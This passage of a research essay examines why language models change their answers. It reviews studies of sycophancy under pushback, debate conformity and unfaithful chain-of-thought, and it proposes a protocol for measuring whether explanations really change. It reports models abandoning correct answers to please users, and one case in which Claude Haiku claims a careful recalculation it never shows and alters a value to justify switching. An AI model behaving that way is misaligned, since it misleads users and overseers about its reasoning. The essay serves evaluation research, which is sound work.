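| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 1,193 |

These figures leave out the brief changes. A simple average of the four percentages is 37%, while weighting them by the number of queries gives 31%, close to the reported 32%. The paper's title fits tool choice well, but on mathematics the model changed its answer in three quarters of cases. Cutting nearly all the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by about 60 on mathematics. Most of a model's explanations can't be afterthoughts when it has to calculate an answer.

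Datta and colleagues regard much of the text after the last change of answer as redundant, but a model may use that text to check its answer. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks redundant, but only in hindsight, because the answer would have changed if the check had found an error.

The researchers' attempt to stop models early illustrates this. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to predict when the answer would no longer change. On mathematics, a probe trained on all four tasks saved 502 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Saving 1,048 tokens lowered accuracy by 19 points according to the paper's tables, but by closer to 4 according to its text. The probe evidently stopped some responses too soon.

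Later text can also strengthen a weak preference. For multiple-choice questions, the method records only the most probable option. If that option's probability rises from 40% to 95%, the answer counts as unchanged, even though the reasoning made the model much more certain.

### When a model changes its mind after reading other answers

The experiment with Qwen3-4B followed single responses that nobody had challenged, but many flips happen after the model has read something new. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, applied forced answers to this situation. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's responses, and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy saw only its own previous response.

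The researchers selected the responses in which a copy changed its answer. They forced the copy to answer after it had read the messages for that round but before it wrote any reasoning, then checked whether this early answer matched the one it eventually gave.

| Model | Forced answer matches the new answer, after reading others | Forced answer matches the new answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
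| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two thirds of the changes that followed a debate were therefore predictable before the model had written anything. These figures slightly understate the true share, because even after the model's complete reasoning, the forced answer matched the written one in only 87% to 98% of changes.

Batra and colleagues tested whether the position of the forced answer could explain the result, since that answer normally comes after a long stretch of text. On Qwen, they inserted a neutral sentence, repeated until it was as long as the model's real reasoning. The match was 62.9% after debate and 15.6% after reflection. This gap of 47.3 points was about as large as before, so the amount of text made little difference.

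A second control inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question of the same kind. This reduced the gap to 4.6 points, which Batra and colleagues interpret as evidence that arbitrary reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the reduction came from the rate after reflection, which more than doubled to 48.0%, while the rate after debate fell only to 52.6%.

The number of possible answers may explain why. More than four fifths of the benchmark's fixed-option questions have only two options. On those questions, a forced answer matches the eventual new answer whenever it differs from the old one. If irrelevant text just makes the model less likely to repeat its old answer, both rates should move towards 50%. Both ended up close to 50%, so the second control may show how easily irrelevant text disrupts a model's answers and give little evidence about when the model decides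 on a new one.

Even a decision made while reading can rest on reasons. The copies read arguments as well as answers, and Batra and colleagues measured the influence of each on Qwen by removing one or the other. They used logits, a logarithmic scale for how strongly the model prefers one option to another. The arguments alone shifted its preference towards the other copy's answer by 1.31 logits, and the answer alone by 0.59. (An argument often gives away its conclusion, so the two aren't entirely separate.)

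If a model accepts a new premise while reading, it has revised its reasoning before it writes anything, so an answer that comes before its explanation is not necessarily an answer-only change. In the reflection results, by contrast, the models had nothing new to read, and between 65% and 87% of their changes were not yet predictable when they began to write.

### Corrections that depend on written work

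In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged ten models with questions such as "Are you sure?". The models often abandoned correct answers, and how often they did so depended on the wording of the challenge. Much of the later research on sycophancy also counted abandoned correct answers, and focused less on whether a challenge led models to correct wrong ones.

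In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both and varied how much the model could write before its final answer. Four small open models each chose one of four options, and a user then objected without giving a reason. Lee limited the model's reply to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (for one model, the lower limit was 256), then forced a final answer.

With the lower limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With the higher limit, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. About two thirds of its first answers were right, so accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the lower limit and rose by 5.7 points with the higher one. The 1.3-point drop is too small to be statistically reliable.

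This comparison is a form of forced answer completion. Lee had the models always pick the most probable next token, so a long reply should begin with essentially the same 96 tokens as the short one. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen had corrected about 42 answers after 96 tokens and about 147 by the end. At least 105 of the 147 corrections, or 71%, therefore depended on what it wrote after that point. Qwen also abandoned more right answers when it wrote more, with the number rising from about 55 to 90.

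Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to respond immediately after reading the objection. When it could write a full reply, it corrected 33.7% of its wrong answers and abandoned 19.7% of its right ones.

Lee also looked in the models' internal states, recorded after the objection but before the reply, for early signs that an answer would change. Lee trained a probe to distinguish the wrong answers a model would correct from those it would keep, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. For Qwen3-4B, the probe improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence when replies were short, but not when they were long enough for the model to finish its reasoning. The model's state before it replies seems to reflect a general tendency to change its answer, whether right or wrong.

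These experiments show that writing can change a model's answer, but they don't show that the models repaired earlier reasoning. The models gave their first answers as a single letter, without any reasoning, so there was no original explanation to compare with the new one. The reply to the objection was their first chance to work through the question. Lee included no condition in which the models wrote an equally long reply without an objection, so some of the corrections might have happened even without the objection.

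Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide stronger evidence about revision. Their method, SycoLens, replays a conversation up to the model's first answer, with and without one added line of pushback. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models, but the results on written work come from 191,500 replays of an arithmetic task on six of those models.

In that task, a program follows simple rules to repeatedly add one number to another or subtract it, and the model must judge whether the result after many rounds is above or below a threshold. Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recomputing if it contained at least three intermediate values. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recomputed in 15% of replies. Under four of the six polite objections, it recomputed in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the right answer.

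When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite answer, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Re-generation, where the model simply answers again, can produce a similar gap because the model tends to return to its usual answer, which is often right. But on seven of the problems, Sonnet's usual answer was wrong, so re-generation should have made it give up right answers more often. It still gave up wrong answers 41 points more often than right ones.

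Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer under the same objection in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one case, it had traced the program for 54 rounds and found a value of 93, below the threshold of 93.5. The correct value was 87, which is also below the threshold, so its final answer of "smaller" was right even though its value was wrong.

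After the objection, Haiku announced a careful recalculation but showed none of it. It then gave the value as 94, just enough to cross the threshold, and changed its answer to "larger". The new reply shared little text with the original trace, so its overlap score would have been low. A reader who relied on either the score or the announcement would have concluded that the model had redone its reasoning.

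### Revisions the text doesn't show

A model that switches answers without showing its work isn't always just giving in to the user. When the user claimed to be certain, Sonnet showed its work in only 43% of replies and often switched without any, yet it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 45.5 points. It must have had some way of telling them apart that it didn't write down, but Huang and Zhang can't identify it because they examined only the visible text.

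Even a reply that shows its work may reach its answer by a step it leaves out. In a sample of replies that recomputed the arithmetic from scratch, the written rounds were correct in over 98% of cases. Most of the errors were in the final value, which the model stated after it had stopped writing out the rounds.

In a further test, Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one faulty round in Sonnet's own first answer. Sonnet corrected the answer in 57% of replies when the user said the answer was probably wrong, and in 38% when the user only asked whether Sonnet was sure. In a sample of the replies, Sonnet named the faulty round or its true value 39% of the time, and in all of those cases it then corrected the answer. So an explicit correction of this kind was a reliable sign of a revision in this test.

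The absence of an explicit correction is much less informative than its presence. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted false intermediate claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in models' reasoning. They selected 30 mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-72B had not corrected the error unprompted, then told the model to audit its reasoning. It identified the false claim in only 16.7% of cases. Three other prompts, which warned of possible errors or told it to check each value, gave rates between 0% and 23.3%. Under these prompts, the model usually recomputed the right answer but rarely mentioned the false claim.

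The percentages show that a text can understate a revision, as with the silent repairs in RFEval. They don't show how common this is in general, because the model had already failed to name the error in all 30 problems.

Text written after an answer can still affect the model's next answer. When Sonnet's earlier response included a complete, correct derivation, pushback raised the rate at which it abandoned a right answer by only 4 to 6 points. When the earlier response contained just the value and the answer, the increase was 17 to 32 points. On a new set of problems, the difference between the two increases was smaller and not statistically reliable.

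### How timing changes the meaning of a score

The same overlap score supports different conclusions depending on when the model settled on its new answer:

| The model settles on the new answer | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the explanation | It reused its old justification, perhaps leaving out what changed its mind | It wrote a new justification, which may or may not describe what changed its mind |
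| While it writes the explanation | A small change before that point may have decided the answer | New text before that point may have led to the answer, but new text after it did not |
| Only once the explanation is complete | A small change anywhere may have decided the answer, or the choice was close to random | New reasoning is a plausible cause, but new wording for the old reasons is still possible |

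A score for the whole text is especially misleading when the model settles on its answer partway through. Suppose two explanations have 100 words each, and the model settles on its answer after the first 40 words in both. If those 40 words are completely new and the other 60 are repeated, ROUGE-L is 0.60. If the first 40 are repeated and the other 60 are new, it is 0.40. The lower score makes the second pair look more revised, although all of its new text came after the model had settled on its answer.

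Forced answers can help a researcher find which change in the reasoning led to the new answer. In the remainder problem from Kumar and colleagues, if the forced answer stayed at 1 up to the line with the corrected step and became 3 right after it, that small edit would be a good candidate for the cause. If the forced answer was already 3 before the model began its second attempt, the edit would more likely be part of a justification.

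Nobody appears to have measured both explanation overlap and when the new answer settles for a large set of flip pairs. Datta and colleagues and Batra and colleagues measured when answers settled but didn't compare old and new explanations, so we don't know whether models settle on their new answers earlier in flips with high overlap than in flips with low overlap.

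## What a fair comparison of explanations needs

We need baselines to judge whether 0.784 is a high similarity for two explanations with opposite conclusions. Jeripity Venkata used two: explanations of different questions (0.140) and same-answer pairs (0.817). A fair test needs at least two more: explanations from a model that answers again without new information, and arguments that the model writes independently for each of the two answers.

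Pairs of explanations for different questions are too easy a baseline, because even opposing explanations of one question share a topic. Same-answer pairs are better because they hold the topic and the model's usual phrasing roughly constant. In that study, however, each model contributed only one pair per question, so its flip pairs and same-answer pairs concerned different questions. Models may flip most on subjects they know little about, and their explanations may vary more on those subjects whether or not the answer changes. The lower similarity of flip pairs could then come from the subjects rather than the flips. A researcher can avoid this by running each question several times and comparing flip pairs with same-answer pairs for the same question.

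### Arguments written for the opposite answer

Suppose a model argues in one new session that Seki is an astronomer and in another that he is a politician, and sees neither text while it writes the other. The similarity of the two texts, S_opp, shows how much two explanations share when the topic is the same but the reasons differ. Flip pairs then have a place on a scale from opposite arguments (0%) to same-answer pairs (100%):

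position = (S_flip − S_opp) / (S_same − S_opp)

Replacing S_opp with the similarity between explanations of different questions gives the 95% calculated earlier for Jeripity Venkata's flip pairs. If opposite arguments had a similarity of 0.50, the flip pairs would score 90%, which would still support the claim that models mostly repeat themselves. At a similarity of 0.75, they would score only 51%. Nobody seems to have measured S_opp for explanation overlap, so the published figures are compatible with either result.

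The two arguments have to be independent, unlike those in the rewriting test of Dhaini and colleagues, where the overlap is high by design.

Assigned arguments can also be too different. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had language models debate opinion questions in pairs and label how far they agreed. In one experiment, Qian privately told one model to oppose the other's main conclusion. An outside language model judge rated 57.3% of the replies labelled "leaning disagree" as *strong* disagreement, compared with 21.4% in ordinary debates between the same models. Models that argue on instruction may therefore write more one-sided texts than models that change their minds. This would lower S_opp and make flip pairs look more repetitive than they are.

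### Asking again without new information

Many flips would have happened without the challenge that preceded them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured how many with a matched control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each copy reconsidered its first answer in three separate conditions: alone, with the other copies' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when reconsidering alone, 46.9% when they saw the other answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning.

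Of the 2,436 answers that changed after a copy saw the others' answers, 1,342 (55%) had also changed when the copy reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. To isolate the influence of the other copies, the researchers looked only at the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same when the copy reconsidered alone. In 960 of these cases (29.3%), the copy adopted another copy's answer. This figure probably still includes some changes that the other copies didn't cause, because reconsidering once doesn't reveal every unstable answer.

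The 37% baseline applies only to questions on which the copies had disagreed. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and gave the model its earlier answer without the reasoning. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. In three identical calls without the earlier answer, the model's answers differed in 22.4% of comparisons, so seeing its own answer probably makes the model more consistent.

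A control that urges the model to reconsider is itself a treatment, because even a short prompt to reconsider can have a large effect. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a small Qwen model solve mathematics problems twice, the second time with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

A mismatched control can even reverse the result. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 47.8% after seeing other models' answers. The difference would suggest that seeing those answers prevents flips, which may be true, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

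Qian's control is closer to the treatment. It replaces the other model's argument with a neutral sentence, repeated to about the same length, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B then rated its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, its average rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the real argument. In these exchanges, the probability of its chosen answer fell only from 91.2% to 90.9%. The argument had weakened the model's support for its earlier statement, and counting only flips would not have revealed this.

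A re-asking control, in which the model is neutrally asked to answer again, provides pairs of explanations for both changed and unchanged answers without introducing new information. If explanations overlap as much when the answer changes after a challenge as when it changes after a neutral request, the overlap score doesn't measure anything specific to how the model responds to challenges.

### Which answers and which texts to compare

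A flip can be recorded even when the model hasn't changed its answer. A program usually extracts the answer from a model's response and counts it as wrong if it can't find one. If the model reaches its length limit before stating an answer the first time, then states the correct answer the second time, the record shows a wrong answer followed by a right one. The reasoning may be identical in both responses, and the high overlap score would then make it look as if the model had revised only its answer.

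Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent benefit of self-correction comes from this. They split each change in accuracy into a part from answers the program could read both times and a part from answers that became readable or unreadable. Qwen3.5-9B seemed to gain 14.5 percentage points, or 58 answers, on 400 multiple-choice questions. Only 3 of the 58 came from answers that were readable both times. The program had found no usable answer in about a fifth of the first responses.

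The prompt determined whether this effect looked like a gain or a loss. On the same kind of questions, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B seemed to lose 5.3 points from self-correction with prompts that often led to cut-off responses, and to gain 8.0 points with better prompts. Readable answers accounted for a gain of 0.4 points in the first case and a loss of 2.3 points in the second.

An answer that was unreadable the first time may still have changed. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had already written and forced them to add a valid answer. Qwen3.5-9B's gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, well above the 0.8 points from readable answers. The forced answer is a new response, so the 4.5-point difference could be real revisions or a product of the method. Chen and colleagues report that forcing an answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the readable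 part. They attribute this median to 14 combinations of model and task in the abstract and to eight in the text, but it matches the median of the six in their table that meet the stated criterion.

Researchers also have to decide which part of a response counts as the explanation. In Qian's debates, each model returned a reply to its opponent, a label for how far it agreed, its current answer, and a paragraph stating its own position. Depending on the combination of models, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies showed strong agreement under a friendly instruction, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under a hostile one. Yet in debates between two models, the models switched answers in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Even when Qian forced one side to disagree, the other side switched in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates.

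So the wording of a reply depends heavily on tone and on what the other side has just written. Comparing replies would produce low overlap whether or not the model's reasons had changed, so the paragraph stating its position is the better text to compare. In one debate about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with a model called Inkling that it doesn't, but challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms and revised the reasoning in its paragraph, but kept its answer. A same-answer baseline contains an unknown number of such revisions.

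### Comparing steps instead of whole texts

An alternative to scoring whole texts is to split both explanations into steps, pair up the steps that concern the same point, and ask what happened to each. Applied to the train that leaves at 3, takes 2 hours and arrives at 5, this separates the three versions that overlap ranked so misleadingly:

| Compared with the original | Departure | Length of trip | Arrival |
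|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (corrected premise) | Same | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Version B (new answer only) | Same | Same | Contradicted |
| Version C (new wording only) | Same | Same | Same |

Pairing the steps is the difficult part. A program that pairs them by embedding similarity handles negation as poorly as a whole-text score does, but this matters less here because "fits the facts" and "does not fit the facts" should be paired. Unpaired steps are harder to interpret. If a model leaves a premise out of its second explanation, it may have rejected the premise or may only have written more briefly.

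Once the steps are paired, an entailment test can check whether each one implies or contradicts its partner. These tests work better on short statements than on long texts, but Frias's results show that entailment models can fail on unfamiliar material. A test that wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of steps also has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a ten-step explanation (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

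A researcher could also label which answer each step supports, as RFEval does for larger parts of a response. Stance labels are useful when an answer contradicts the reasoning before it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes such a case, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether one place lies south of another. It answered correctly in 8 of 10 attempts, but in only 3 of 10 when the places were in the opposite order. In the other 7, the reasoning was correct until the final yes or no. Labels would make this mismatch obvious, because every step before the last would be marked as supporting the right answer. As with the Seki pair, though, they wouldn't show whether the model had a new reason.

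### Asking a judge whether the reasoning changed

The most direct method is to have a person or a language model read the reasoning and decide whether it changed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used GPT-4o to find changes of direction *within* a single chain of thought. A shift counted only if the text contained both an explicit signal, such as "wait", and a material revision, such as a new method or the correction of an earlier idea. GPT-4o found shifts in about 6.3% of more than a million chains. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of the chains with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Models may shift more often on hard problems, but even on the same problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower in chains with a shift.

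Six volunteers labelled 20 of the chains to check the judge. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of volunteers agreed on 70.3% of chains on average (κ = 0.42). GPT-4o agreed with individual volunteers on 75.8% (κ = 0.51) and with their majority vote on 90% (κ = 0.79). The last figure is the highest because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. It is also based on only 20 chains, 18 of which matched, and a sample that small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

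The volunteers and GPT-4o also followed slightly different rules. The volunteers had to ignore minor arithmetic corrections and look for a change of *method*, while GPT-4o's instructions also counted the correction of an earlier idea. Under the volunteers' rule, replacing the 8 with a 1 in Kumar and colleagues' remainder problem would probably not count as a shift, even though that was the entire correction. A measure of explanation overlap should instead count any change to a premise or step that bears on the answer, however small the edit. It should also drop the requirement of an explicit signal, which excludes every unannounced correction.

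Percentage agreement can be misleading when shifts are rare. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave GPT-4o five differently worded instructions, and the labels agreed on 98% to 99% of chains. A judge that always answered "no shift" would do about as well if only 2% of the chains contained one. The kappas were 0.66 to 0.77, which is good but less impressive.

A judge who compares two explanations should not see the final answers. Someone who knows that the answer changed may look harder for a changed reason and find one.

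### How many pairs a study needs

The gap between flip pairs and same-answer pairs in Jeripity Venkata's study was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of pairs per group needed to detect such a gap:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which means the study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For d = 0.34, the formula gives 136 pairs per group.

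With groups of different sizes, n₁ and n₂, the smallest gap a study can detect with the same power is

d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 71 flip pairs and roughly 291 same-answer pairs, the smallest detectable gap is 0.37 standard deviations, slightly more than the observed gap. No model had more than 13 flip pairs, and with that few, the smallest detectable gap is 0.78 standard deviations even with unlimited same-answer pairs. If each model's scores vary as much as the pooled ones, that is a drop in similarity of about 0.075, more than twice the average drop of 0.033. The figures for individual models therefore can't show which of them change their explanations when they flip.

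The number of questions needed to collect 136 flip pairs depends on the flip rate. At 37%, the rate on the questions that divided the GPT-4o copies, about 370 questions are enough. At 8.8%, the rate for a neutral request to answer again, about 1,550 are needed. In *The Calibration Floor*, the two larger Qwen models typically changed only 0.5% of their readable answers when they reviewed their own work. At that rate, about 27,000 questions would be needed.

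Matching every flip pair with a same-answer pair from the same question reduces the number needed. If the two pairs' scores have a correlation of 0.5, 68 questions are enough. Repeated runs of one question don't count as separate questions, because their scores are similar.

Showing that explanations don't change requires more data, since failing to find a gap doesn't prove that there is none. If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 430 pairs per group to show that flip pairs and same-answer pairs differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

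### A worked protocol

The following protocol combines controls from several of these studies. It is not an established standard, and no study appears to have run it in full.

1. **First answers.** The model explains and then answers each question in a fixed format. The researcher excludes answers that a program can't read and reports how many there were.
2. **Re-asking control.** From each saved first response, the researcher starts five replies to a challenge that contains new information and five replies to a neutral request of the same length. The old explanation is in the context in both conditions, so the model has the same opportunity to copy it.
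3. **Same-answer baseline.** For each question that produced both flips and unchanged answers after the challenge, the researcher compares the overlap of the flip pairs with that of the same-answer pairs. If one question in five qualifies, 340 questions yield the 68 needed above, at a cost of 3,400 second responses.
4. **Step-level comparison.** Two people and a model judge compare the explanations without seeing the answers or the condition. They mark each step as kept, reworded, contradicted, added or dropped, and decide whether the change bears on the answer. The researcher reports their kappa.
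5. **Intervention.** The researcher cuts the old explanation off at the step that changed, inserts the new version of that step, and lets the model finish several times. For comparison, the model also continues from the old step and from a paraphrase of it.

In the remainder problem, the inserted step would replace the 8 with a 1. If the model then reached the new answer in 80% of attempts, compared with 10% after the old step and 12% after the paraphrase, this would show that the changed step can change the answer. If the rate were 12% in all three cases, the changed step would have made no difference.

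| Between the two explanations | Further result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A step that bears on the answer changed | The inserted step leads to the new answer | Probably a reasoning revision, even if overlap is high |
| A step that bears on the answer changed | The inserted step makes little difference | The new step may justify an answer that something else decided |
| Only the wording changed | Flips are much more common after the challenge than after the neutral request | An answer-only change, or a revision the model didn't write down |
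| Only the wording changed | Flips are equally common in both conditions | An unstable answer, probably unrelated to the challenge |

The first row also depends on the baseline. If steps change just as often when the answer stays the same, the model may write new reasons each time it answers. The intervention shows that a step can change the answer, but the model may have changed its answer for another reason.

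These readings don't use explanation overlap, so the protocol can test that measure. If pairs in which only the wording changed score clearly higher than pairs with a changed step, overlap is useful for selecting cases in larger collections. Comparing independently written opposing arguments would show how high a score must be to suggest repeated reasons rather than just a shared topic.
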